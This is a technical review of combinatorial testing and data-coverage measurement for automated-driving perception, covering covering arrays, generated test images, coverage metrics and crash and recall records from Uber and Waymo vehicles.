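*An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, by Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), is the best comparison of covering arrays with other methods. They tested two prototypes of an automatic emergency braking system in a simulator. The scenes, based on Euro NCAP's tests, contained up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians. The attributes were mostly the types, positions and speeds of road users.

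The researchers ran a pairwise suite and a 3-way suite, then tried random testing and search-based testing ten times each. Random testing picked allowed values at random. Search-based testing used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and modifies the scenes that came closest to a collision. The researchers distinguished five types of crash: hitting the vehicle ahead, and hitting either of the two pedestrians with the front or the side of the car.

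| Method | Tests per run | System 1: tests ending in a crash | System 1: crash types per run | System 2: tests ending in a crash | System 2: crash types per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise suite | 978 | 3.7% | 4 | 7.9% | 5 |
| 3-way suite | 21,418 | 8.6% | 5 | 8.9% | 5 |
| Search, ten runs | 897–1,024 | 19.9% | 2–5 | 42.1% | 3–4 |
| Random, ten runs | 978 | 4.0% | 2–4 | 3.5% | 3–4 |

The 3-way suite found every type of crash in both systems, which the other two methods did not do reliably. But it had more than twice as many tests as all ten runs of either method combined. On the first system, its size alone could explain its advantage. The rarest crash there, hitting the vehicle ahead, occurred at about the same rate in the suite (twice in 21,418 tests) as in random testing (once in 9,780). One search run found all five types with only 1,005 tests.

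The result for the second system is stronger. The car never hit the second pedestrian with its front in 9,417 search tests or 9,780 random tests. The 3-way suite caused this crash 286 times. At that rate, 9,780 tests would have produced about 130 such crashes, so luck can't explain why random testing produced none. The pairwise suite caused it once in 978 tests. The covering arrays evidently reached a region that the other methods missed.

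Search was much better at producing crashes of any kind, because it kept returning to the easiest ones. It therefore suits a developer who wants many examples of a known weakness, while a covering array is better for finding out which kinds of weakness exist. Klück and colleagues consider the methods complementary but leave open what strength of covering array an automated driving function needs.

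This result concerns a complete driving function and can't be transferred to perception alone. Each prototype contains object detection and brake control, and it fails a test only if the car hits something. A crash may mean that the system detected the pedestrian late, that it braked too gently, or that a parked car hid the pedestrian. In the first system, the pedestrian from the right was sometimes behind parked vehicles or outside the radar's field of view, and more image training would not fix that. Conversely, the system could miss a pedestrian for half a second, still stop in time, and pass the test.

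The attributes also leave out most of what makes an image unusual to a perception model. The model of the scene covers moving objects but omits the road and its surroundings, so the attributes do not include lighting or background. The five "faults" are types of collision, and each could result from several different weaknesses. The researchers did not check whether scenes that cause crashes in the simulator also cause them on a real road.

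### Asking an image generator for the combination

Text-to-image generators can draw a scene from a short description without anyone building three-dimensional models. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, used a 3-way covering array to choose the descriptions for one. Describing a minivan by viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background gave 18,720 combinations, from which they selected 1,230. Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator, drew 16 images of each. The researchers gave the images to five classifiers, which name the object in a picture but don't have to locate it.

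The classifiers identified minivans in a neutral setting with near-total confidence. However, VGG16, an older network, classified a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest as a snowplough in 25% of images. A second network, ViT-B/16, still recognised the minivan when the researchers changed only one attribute of the neutral scene, but classified 300 of 1,000 minivans as snowploughs when they changed all the attributes.

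This compositional failure has a plausible cause. Compared with minivans, snowploughs are more often orange and more often seen in snow, and a plough would be hidden in a view from behind. Each clue is weak, but together they outweigh the vehicle's shape. In a statistical analysis, at least three attributes were needed to explain most of the variation in the "snowplough" answers, so a pairwise test suite could easily have missed this failure.

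The result holds only if the generator drew minivans. If it drew an orange snowplough instead, the classifier was right. Metzen and colleagues checked the generator in a simpler setting, with 40,000 pictures of cars in 100 combinations of colour, type and background. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, classified about 89% of the pictures as showing the requested combination, and the figure was at least 85% for every combination. CLIP also makes mistakes, so this check can't replace human review.

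They also ranked combinations by the median result of the 16 images. This limits the influence of a few wrong images, but also of a real failure that affects only a few images. In a test with 20 errors they had planted in a classifier, 16 images per combination were enough to place the planted error at or near the top of the ranking. An older version of Stable Diffusion did better in this test than two newer ones because it followed the descriptions more closely.

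Another classifier, ConvNeXt-B, called only 1% of the same minivans snowploughs. This suggests that most of the pictures did show minivans. But when the researchers found 16 real photographs that matched the description, the results were different:

| Classifier | "Snowplough" on generated images | "Snowplough" on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 25% | 8 of 16 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 1% | 6 of 16 |

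The real photographs confirm the weakness and show that the generated images badly underestimated it for ConvNeXt-B, which had seemed almost unaffected. With only 16 photographs, the true rate for that model could be anywhere from about 15% to 65%, but even the low end is far above 1%. A developer who chose ConvNeXt-B because of its results on generated images would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

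### Controlling the position and angle of a car

*Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2023) splits image generation among several models, because a written description is a poor way to specify that a car should be turned by exactly 50° and partly hidden. SCROD cuts a car out of a real photograph, repaints it, and uses another network to draw it from a new angle. It then sets the car's size and position and fills in a background, either a plain colour or a generated scene.

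The researchers tested five detectors on plain backgrounds in 11 colours, with 16 versions of each rotated car. The average error rate ranged from 7% for YOLOv5x6, the largest model, to 59% for YOLOv5n, a small one. In the generated street scenes, very small changes could alter a detector's output. The detector FCOS labelled a purple coupé on a foggy street as a suitcase in all 16 images at a rotation of −80°, and as a car in all 16 at −70°.

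Boreiko and colleagues argue that artefacts don't cause these errors, because most of the errors affect mainly one detector and disappear after a minor change. Faster R-CNN, for instance, never failed on the purple coupé. This is good evidence that the picture shows a recognisable car, but weaker evidence that FCOS would fail on a real purple coupé, since one detector may be more sensitive than another to the slight distortions that rotation introduces.

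The researchers also chose their main examples partly because the other detectors did well on them, so the examples can't show how common such specific errors are. By contrast, all five detectors had error rates between 83% and 98% on a black sports car at −90° against blue, with answers that included an aeroplane, a computer mouse and a giraffe. When every detector fails, the image itself may be the cause, and someone should check it before attributing the errors to the detectors.

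A later tool by the same researchers, BEV2EGO, places several cars on a road. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024), in *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, used it to create 1,200 scenes with two cars each and nine images per scene. They scored each detector by how far its confidence in the label "car" fell short of 100%, taking the median of the nine images:

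| Detector | Score on COCO photographs (higher is better) | Shortfall on generated scenes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, newer version | 46.7 | 11.2 |
| RT-DETR-l | 52.4 | 17.6 |
| YOLOv5x6 | 54.1 | 31.5 |
| YOLOv8n | 36.6 | 43.2 |
| YOLOv5n | 27.5 | 49.5 |

YOLOv5x6 was the best of the five on ordinary photographs but only third on the generated scenes. Part of the difference may come from how the detectors assign confidence. A detector that finds every car with 70% confidence scores worse here than one that finds every car with 90% confidence.

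BEV2EGO also corrects some errors in the generated images. Background generators tend to extend a car beyond its outline, which turns it into a larger vehicle and makes its label wrong. SCROD's background model sometimes placed cars on trees or on the sea. The researchers compared four background models on 120 scenes, measuring whether the cars kept their outlines and using an image-reading model to check whether the road and the requested cars were present. The model they chose, which also receives a map of the road, did best on both checks.

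### Measuring the gap between synthetic and real results

Boreiko and colleagues compared BEV2EGO's results for one attribute, the overlap between cars, with results on photographs. They took pictures of two cars and moved one in front of the other in small steps, which gave 600 images with known amounts of overlap. As more of the car was hidden, the detectors' scores changed in nearly the same order as on the generated images, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would be perfect agreement).

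A rank correlation compares only the order of results. If a detector missed 10%, 20% and 30% of cars at three levels of overlap in generated images, but 1%, 2% and 3% in real ones, the correlation would still be 1. The "real" images were also cut and pasted, and the comparison covered only cars seen from the side. The comparison supports using BEV2EGO to study overlap, but doesn't validate the results for colour, snow or unusual angles.

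Tests on generated images can underestimate or overestimate a model's failures on real ones. ConvNeXt-B did much better on generated minivans than on real ones. In the experiments by Gairola and colleagues, unusual combinations of objects reduced DINOv3's performance more in generated scenes than in photographs, even though volunteers recognised nearly all of the generated objects. Human review can therefore confirm that an image shows the right thing without establishing that a model will respond to it as it would to a photograph. Because the error can go in either direction, testers can't apply a standard correction to synthetic results, such as halving every failure rate.

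The best check would be a set of real images with the same combinations. Boreiko and colleagues point out that no dataset of real scenes has the detailed labels this would need, so they generate images instead. The problem is worst for the rarest combinations, which most need synthetic images and have the fewest real photographs to compare them with.

Image generators have the same difficulty as the models they are used to test, because they also learn from recorded images. A generator that has rarely encountered someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road may add a rider or a street lamp, because its training images usually contained one. The model would then pass an easier test than the row requires.

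Driving world models generate video that responds to the car's own movements. They could let a tester examine tracking and braking without building a simulated city, but the person and the bicycle would have to remain the same objects from frame to frame and move in a physically possible way. Checking single images would not catch a bicycle that vanishes halfway across the road.

### Failures to follow up and passes to distrust

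Images can be generated quickly enough to test each combination many times, which matters because a few passes prove little. If a model passes all 16 images of a combination, its true failure rate on such images could still be as high as 17% (at the usual 95% confidence level). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 images without a failure, or about 370,000 images for all 1,230 minivan combinations. At roughly 50 seconds per image, the sum of the times reported for SCROD's steps, this would take about seven months on one graphics processor, or two days on a hundred.

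Generating more images reduces only the uncertainty from chance. If 11% of the pictures don't show the requested combination, as CLIP's judgement of the car pictures suggests, then all the failures in a measured failure rate of 5% could come from wrong pictures. The measured rate could also be too low, if the wrong pictures were easier than the right ones. Someone has to inspect the failures and a sample of the passes before the rate is informative, and even then it applies only to the combination as the generator depicts it.

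A failure on a synthetic image is easier to use than a pass, because it gives the developer a specific scene to check. If a generated image suggests that a detector misses people pushing bicycles in the dark, a test team can stage the scene on a closed road with a real person, a real bicycle and the vehicle's own camera, and repeat it with one element changed at a time. If the detector fails there too, the image has helped find a real failure, even if it looked artificial. An authority could count a pass on synthetic images as evidence only for attributes on which the developer has compared synthetic and real results.

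## Measuring which combinations existing datasets contain

Generated images are most useful for combinations that a developer lacks in recorded data. The developer may have millions of camera frames, some of which may already show a person pushing a bicycle along an unlit road. To find out, the developer has to label each image with a value for every attribute, count the combinations, and list those that are absent or rare.

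### From recordings to a list of gaps

The audit can use the same domain model as a covering array. The vehicle's log supplies some of the labels, such as time of day and place, but others, such as object type, have to come from the image. Counting encounters is better than counting frames, because a camera that records 30 frames per second takes 300 pictures of one cyclist in ten seconds, all with the same coat, street and lighting.

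The list of missing combinations can be unmanageably long. If a dataset has ten attributes, each with four possible values, and no images of snow at night, that one gap accounts for 4^8 = 65,536 missing combinations of all ten attributes. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) treats finding such underlying gaps as a separate problem from choosing new data to fill them. In its example, which uses criminal records, a classifier did acceptably on a random test set but badly on minority groups. Adding data for the missing combinations improved its results for those groups.

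Gaps are common in image collections too. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) measured how well three datasets cover pairs of a class and a visual property, on a scale where 0 means the pair never occurs. Coverage was below 0.05 for 26.9% of pairs in a set of celebrity faces, 33.9% in a set of skin lesions and 67.2% in a set of birds. Resampling the images so that every class was equally common left the ranking of pairs largely unchanged. A developer who adds more images of cyclists to a dataset may therefore still have no images of cyclists at night.

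More than half of the bird pairs never occurred, but many of the missing pairs probably don't exist in nature, since a species with red wings has no blue-winged members. Someone has to separate the impossible combinations from those the cameras happened to miss.

Tests that engineers write by hand also miss some combinations. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) cites an analysis of such tests at Bombardier Transportation, a train manufacturer. The tests covered an average of 78.6% of pairs, 57% of triples and 13% of 6-way combinations.

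### Labelling by machine

Millions of images are too many to label by hand, so a developer might use a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images. The developer asks the same questions about every image ("Is anyone pushing a bicycle?", "Is the road lit?") and accepts only answers from the domain model's list of values. Combinations have a higher error rate than single attributes, because the label for a combination is right only if every part of it is. If the model labels each of four attributes with 97% accuracy and the errors are independent, all four labels are right for about 89% of images (0.97^4).

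Labelling errors distort the counts of rare combinations most. Suppose ten images in a million show a person pushing a bicycle on an unlit road. The labelling model correctly flags nine of them, but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other images. It will flag about 1,009 images, of which about 1,000 are mistakes, and the audit will list a very rare combination as well covered.

A statistical correction exists in principle. If q is the share of images flagged, s the share of real cases that the model recognises and f its rate of false alarms, the true share is

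p = (q − f) / (s − f).

With the figures above, this recovers the ten images. But if the developer had estimated f as 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the answer would be about 121 images. Telling those two rates apart would take hundreds of thousands of hand-checked labels. It is much easier to have a person count the real ones among the 1,009 flagged images.

Missed cases are harder to correct, because nobody will look through the other 999,000 images. They may also be concentrated in the combinations that matter. If the labelling model does worse on objects in unusual combinations, as CLIP and OpenCLIP did in experiments by Gairola and colleagues, it will tend to miss the same pedestrians as the perception model. A developer can reduce this risk by searching images that meet most of the conditions, such as all those with a person, a bicycle and a dark sky.

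When measuring coverage, a false alarm does more harm than a miss. One wrong label is enough to make an empty cell look filled, and the developer then stops looking for that combination. A miss at worst leads the developer to collect more images of a combination it already had.

### Three ways to compare the counts

Suppose a developer has 1,000 training images of pedestrians and 1,000 from a region where it wants to operate next:

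| Person | Light | Position | Training images | New region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without bicycle | Day | On a crossing | 600 | 500 |
| Without bicycle | Dark | On a crossing | 250 | 200 |
| Pushing bicycle | Day | On a crossing | 99 | 0 |
| Pushing bicycle | Dark | On a crossing | 1 | 200 |
| Without bicycle | Day | Away from a crossing | 50 | 0 |
| Without bicycle | Dark | Away from a crossing | 0 | 100 |

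**Combination coverage** can be measured for a dataset in the same way as for a test suite. The training images contain 10 of the 12 possible pairs, or 83%. The two missing pairs are a bicycle away from a crossing and darkness away from a crossing.

**Set-difference coverage**, which Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced, compares two datasets with each other. It is the share of combinations in one dataset that are absent from the other:

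(combinations in A but not in B) ÷ (combinations in A).

The new region's images contain nine pairs, and only darkness away from a crossing is absent from training, so the difference is 1/9, or 11%. In the other direction, the training images contain ten pairs, and the new region lacks two of them (bicycles by day and people away from a crossing by day), so the difference is 2/10, or 20%. A result of 0 means that B contains every combination in A, and 1 means that it contains none of them.

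Set-difference coverage treats bicycles in the dark as covered, although the training data contain only one such image and the new region has 200. **Combination frequency differencing**, from Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2022), compares how often each combination occurs. It uses a test defined in a 2021 NIST paper by Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, in which a combination distinguishes dataset A from dataset B if its count in A is more than T times its count in B. The analyst chooses T. With T = 10, two pairs distinguish the new region from the training data: darkness away from a crossing (100 images against 0) and a bicycle in the dark (200 against 1). If the datasets differ in size, the analyst should compare each combination's share of its dataset instead of its count.

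The 2022 paper reports tests of the method on physical unclonable functions, circuits that identify a device by tiny manufacturing differences, rather than on images. It describes the results as preliminary.

Neither dataset contains a person pushing a bicycle away from a crossing, so neither comparison shows that this combination is missing. An analyst who assumes that the two datasets together contain everything relevant will overlook it. Only combination coverage reveals the gap, because it uses the full list of possible pairs. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker describe a similar gap in a small driving simulation, which includes snow under cloud and dry roads in sunshine but never snow in sunshine.

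NIST teaches these methods with CODEX (Coverage of Data Explorer), a software tool that counts the combinations in a dataset and plots a model's performance against coverage.

### Moving a model from one region to another

The best-known test of set-difference coverage uses satellite images of California. The task was to decide whether an image contained an aeroplane. Lanus, Lee and Freeman give the coverage figures in 2024 slides titled *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, and Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, give the sizes of the datasets:

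| Training region | Training images | Test region | Test region's pairs missing from training | Result in the test region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 21,151 | North | 12% | Accuracy fell |
| North | 10,849 | South | 2% | No fall |

The model trained on the smaller dataset transferred better, so the number of images can't explain the difference. The set difference is consistent with which model transferred better, and Kuhn and colleagues conclude that it could have predicted the result.

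One pair of regions is very little evidence for a prediction, however, because a useless measure would have had a 50% chance of picking the right direction. The researchers also knew the outcome early on. SERC's *Certification in Operational Environments* (2020), slides from a US defence-funded research centre, already reported the drop from south to north and proposed coverage as one way to anticipate such drops. The southern images may also be easier, in which case any model would lose accuracy going north and none would lose it going south. Ruling out these possibilities would take many pairs of regions, with predictions made before anyone tests the models.

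A follow-up experiment tested whether the measure helps in choosing new data. Lanus and Freeman (2025) report in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that retraining with a few target-region images chosen to fill the gaps gave higher accuracy than retraining with the same number chosen at random.

### Rotated digits and rice grains

In a more detailed test, reported in the 2022 paper *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four attributes: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how much ink it contains, and its place on a map of image features that a second network had learned.

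| Rotation | Accuracy | Training pairs missing from the rotated images | Rotated images' pairs missing from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the third column rises, but it has little relation to the last column, which counts the combinations that the model will meet in a new region and has never trained on. This is awkward because a developer would naturally check that count before entering the region.

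The kind of gap shown in the last column does matter for single images. At 45°, the network was right on 49% of images whose pairs all occurred in training and on 18% of images with at least one new pair. At 90°, the figures were 21% and 9%. Images with new pairs were therefore harder, but covering every pair in training did not prevent failure, since the network was still wrong on about four out of five covered images at 90°.

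The correlation between coverage and error also depends on one attribute, the place on the feature map. It disappeared when the researchers left that attribute out, because the other attributes hardly change when a digit rotates. Similarly, if an audit of road images had no attribute for lighting, it could find no difference between a daytime dataset and a night-time one.

Filling the gaps did not always help. When Cody and colleagues continued training the network only on rotated digits with new pairs, its accuracy did not improve. Mixing these digits into a random sample gave a worse result than the random sample alone, whereas drawing extra images from the same neighbourhoods of the feature map gave a better one. This conflicts with the aeroplane result. For driving data, it may help to collect ordinary variations around a missing combination as well as a few extreme examples of it.

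Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, used six small tabular datasets on subjects such as wine, rice grains and tumours. They measured the set difference between the training data and the correctly classified examples, and between the training data and the misclassified ones. The gap between the two set differences varied greatly across datasets. Converting the data to a representation that pushes the classes apart widened the gap in 10 of 18 comparisons, left it unchanged in five and narrowed it in three, all on the rice data.

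Part of that gap may come from the sizes of the groups, because the measure was the share of training combinations missing from each group. If a classifier is right on 92 of 100 examples, the eight errors contain fewer combinations than the 92 correct answers, whatever caused the errors. This would also help explain why the gap grew with the classifier's accuracy.

### Finding the attributes that matter

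An audit depends on its list of attributes, which a controlled experiment can test. Lanus and Freeman describe such an experiment on another set of satellite images of aircraft. The researchers removed a chosen combination from the training data, trained a model from scratch with the same number of images, and tested it on a fixed set that contained all the combinations. If the model did significantly worse on the removed combination, they counted that combination's attributes as important.

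Image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both precision (the share of reported aircraft that were real) and recall (the share of real aircraft that the model found). Season affected only recall, and the satellite's viewing angle affected neither. The evidence for an effect of season is weak (p = 0.038, in one of fifteen comparisons), but the evidence for landscape is strong (p ≤ 0.0007).

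The researchers created the gaps themselves and kept the amount of data constant, so their experiment provides better evidence than a correlation between two existing datasets. However, each combination requires another round of training, so a developer of a large perception model could practically test only a few suspected attributes this way.

### How often a combination has to occur

Testing a combination once is often enough for ordinary software, but a single training image of it may have no noticeable effect on a model, because models learn gradually from repeated examples. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore developed ways to measure how often each combination occurs in training data, and tested how skewed frequencies affect a model. They made three observations in a pilot study.

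Performance may go up or down as the skew increases. In the cow example, learning the skew helps if the test images share it and hurts if they don't.

Measures of feature importance, which rate how much a model's answers depend on each attribute, do not predict the effect of skew. The pilot gives no support for balancing only the attributes with high ratings. A rating for lighting alone need not reflect how the model handles lighting and bicycles together.

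More data may not solve the problem, as one would expect if the new data have the same skew as the old. This is consistent with the experiment in which Uselis and colleagues quadrupled the number of images without adding combinations.

The pilot used one openly available dataset and several classical machine-learning algorithms, a term that usually refers to methods such as decision trees rather than deep neural networks. Its results are a reason to distrust simple rules such as "100 images of every pair are enough", but measuring the size of the effect in a pedestrian detector would require repeating the pilot with a detector and road images.

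### Relations between objects

A list of attributes can record that an image contains a bicycle and a car, but it can't distinguish a bicycle on the car's roof from one beside the car unless an engineer included an attribute for this. The labels that Gladisch and colleagues used to measure public driving datasets had the same limit.

A scene graph keeps this information. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) defines it as nodes for the objects in a scene and edges for the spatial relations between them. The bicycle on the roof becomes "bicycle – on – car", and the one in the road becomes "bicycle – beside – car".

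*S3C* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) uses scene graphs to measure coverage. It converts the sensor data for each scene into a graph and uses the graphs to determine which kinds of scene a dataset contains. An engineer can also compare the graphs with a written test specification to see how much of it the dataset covers. In a simulation study of camera-based vehicles, S3C was better than existing techniques at distinguishing the classes of input that caused failures. The researchers also tried it on open datasets, where they found both shortcomings and potential.

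Counting complete graphs quickly becomes impractical as the number of objects grows. Ten objects form 45 pairs, and if each pair can have one of five relations, there are 5^45 possible graphs, or about 3 × 10^31, so almost every busy street would count as new. Counting small pieces of the graphs is more practical. Ten object types and five relations give 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 pieces of the form "bicycle – on – car", and four values of lighting raise this to 2,000. A developer could treat these pieces as combinations and apply any of the three measures to them.

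The graph can only record relations that are in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary includes "near" but not "holding", a person pushing a bicycle and a person waiting next to one have the same graph. For real video, a program also has to estimate the relations from the image, and its mistakes affect the counts just as labelling errors do. The 2026 paper on scenario extraction notes that few open-source graph generators are easy to use for this purpose. For real video, it uses roadscene2vec, which researchers originally built for tasks such as predicting collisions.

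### Coverage inside the network

Other researchers measure what a test set does inside the model. The units of a neural network are also called neurons, and a neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold. Neuron coverage is

neurons activated by at least one test ÷ all neurons.

The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where engineers check that their tests have run every line of code.

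In *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues compared the neuron coverage of combinatorial tests with that of DeepTest, a tool that alters photographs to activate more neurons. They used the steering networks Rambo and Chauffeur and the altered photographs from their earlier work. A single original photograph activated between 6% and 22% of the 1,427 neurons they examined in Chauffeur. The full combinatorial suites more than doubled the number of activated neurons for 16 of 19 photographs.

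They then randomly sampled the combinatorial suites to match the number of DeepTest images. On average, the samples activated more neurons than the DeepTest images for 18 of 19 photographs with Rambo and all 19 with Chauffeur, though three of Chauffeur's differences were marginal. They compared the samples only with DeepTest's simpler mode, which applies changes cumulatively. They excluded the guided mode, which searches for higher coverage, because it does not guarantee valid images. They also did not compare how many steering errors each method found, so the result favours combinatorial tests only if higher neuron coverage is useful.

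In a passage quoted by Cody and colleagues, Li, Ma, Xu and Cao (2019) reported initial experiments on natural images in which the number of misclassified images in a test set did not correlate with the set's coverage of the network. They also argued that most of the possible activation patterns correspond to artificial inputs designed to fool the model, and few to anything a camera would record. A tester who tries to increase coverage may therefore end up with strange images instead of relevant ones.

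Cody and colleagues found that coverage correlated with error in their digit experiment, and they present this as a rebuttal of Li and colleagues. Both results can be right, because Cody and colleagues measured coverage of data attributes, while Li and colleagues were writing about coverage of neurons. Together, the results support measuring coverage of the data.

Neuron coverage is also badly suited to finding compositional failures. An image of a bicycle by day and an image of an empty road at night might together activate the neurons for bicycles and for darkness, so both would count as covered even if no image showed a bicycle in the dark. Measures that count combinations of neurons avoid this problem, but an engineer still can't turn a missing pair of neurons into a scene to film. An approval authority would also need access to the network's internals to check the coverage figure, whereas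 it could audit the data with only the images and their labels.

### Whether higher coverage goes with fewer failures

The experiments by Madan and colleagues on viewing angles and the removal experiment on aircraft support the claim that covering more combinations in training data improves a model, but only for particular attributes. It doesn't follow that a dataset with 95% coverage produces a safer detector than one with 90%, because the missing 5% may contain the combination that matters, and a combination may count as covered even if it appears in only one image.

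In two simulation studies, test suites with higher coverage tended to find more failures. *PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) measures which distinct surroundings a vehicle has faced, based on its sensor readings and the space it could physically reach. For two vehicles tested in two simulators, this coverage had a high positive correlation with the number of crashes the tests found. *Towards Reliable AI* (Neelofar and Aleti, 2023) reports that its measures of a test suite's diversity and coverage correlated strongly with the number of bugs the suite detected.

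Such correlations help a tester choose between suites, provided the suites are the same size, since adding tests tends to raise both coverage and the number of failures found. They don't show that the vehicle is safer after testing, which depends on whether the developer fixes the failures and whether the fixes work on real roads.

An authority would want to know whether vehicles whose training data covers more combinations fail less often in traffic, and none of these studies measured that. A developer could approach the question by training several detectors on equally large datasets with different coverage and counting their misses on separately recorded drives. To distinguish a miss rate of 20% from one of 10% with reasonable confidence, the developer would need about 200 encounters with a given combination. If that combination occurs once every 10,000 kilometres, the developer would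 have to record two million kilometres of driving, although the same recordings could be used to test every detector.

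## Crashes, recalls and fleet records involving unusual combinations

Records from public roads show how complete vehicles behaved, with their sensors, tracking and braking software all running. The most detailed record covers a fatal crash that US investigators reconstructed almost second by second. For later incidents, the main sources are news reports and manufacturers' own recall notices. A car can mishandle an unusual combination because it misses an object, mislabels it, predicts its movement wrongly or chooses the wrong response, and a test on single images can find only the first two of these errors.

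### The pedestrian in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the fullest account of the Tempe crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle was driving itself at about 72 km/h with a human operator on board. The woman with the bicycle was crossing a road lit by street lamps, so "unlit night" would be the wrong value for this scene. Investigators who visited at the same time of night could see considerably more than the crash video shows.

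The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its classification and forecast kept changing:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, as are all the rest) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
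| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The changing labels led to wrong forecasts because the software ignored an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed and relied partly on a typical goal for each type of object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crossing, but it could predict from the person's movement that they would cross if the label stayed "pedestrian" for long enough. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to the lack of a crossing there and a design that did not allow for jaywalking.

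The label "bicycle" was partly right, since the woman was pushing one. But a pushed bicycle moves with the person pushing it, and the software ignored the positions that would have shown it crossing the lane.

The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. It needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits (7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³), so it could have stopped in time if the software had correctly predicted the pedestrian's path then. By 1.2 seconds before the crash, it was too late to stop. The software then held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid hard braking for false alarms. After that, the car began to slow only gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard when that could only soften a collision, and it hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

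The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator looking at her phone instead of the road, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash.

The lack of a crossing clearly mattered, because the forecasting rules treated people differently away from crossings. The bicycle probably mattered too, since it explains one of the wrong labels. Darkness probably mattered least, because radar and lidar emit their own signals and made all the classifications in the table. The crash did involve an unusual combination, but much of the fault lay in rules that engineers had written, so it is a poor example of a camera model failing in the dark.

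### The towed pickup in Phoenix

On 11 December 2023, a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards. The tow truck was driving along a central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane, where the Waymo was approaching from behind. The tow truck didn't stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt.

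Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the notice that US law requires for a safety defect, attributes the fault to motion prediction. The software could incorrectly predict the movement of a towed vehicle when the vehicle's rearmost axle was steered sharply, so that the vehicle stayed at an angle instead of following directly behind the tow truck. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the towed vehicle, and NHTSA also describes the defect as inaccurate prediction.

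None of these documents mentions a failure to detect the pickup or gives the label the software assigned to it. Tow trucks, pickups and turning lanes are all familiar, but a vehicle normally moves roughly where it points or follows whatever is pulling it, and this pickup did neither. A tester who compared the software's object list with the road might have found the pickup in the right place and given the automated car a pass.

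### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

In three later recalls the combination also mattered:

| | School buses, 2025 | Flooded road, 2026 | Officer directing traffic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | The bus | The water | The officer, until other traffic got in the way |
| Classified | A vehicle to wait for, but also one not to obstruct | Potentially impassable | A signal to stop |
| Predicted | That the car was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle | Not stated | Not stated |
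| What the car did | Slowed or stopped, then passed the bus | Slowed but drove on | Stopped, then moved off and hit another vehicle |

US drivers must wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars slowed or stopped for these buses, but a separate feature is designed to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. That feature had not caused problems with school buses until a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. Some cars then drove on because the software classified them as being in the way. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to this behaviour.

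Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns an empty car that detected water that might be too deep on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit, and continued at reduced speed. The report limits the defect to higher-speed roads, so it depended on both the water and the type of road. As an interim remedy, Waymo stopped its cars from driving where and when a higher-speed road was likely to flood, in effect removing the combination from the operational design domain.

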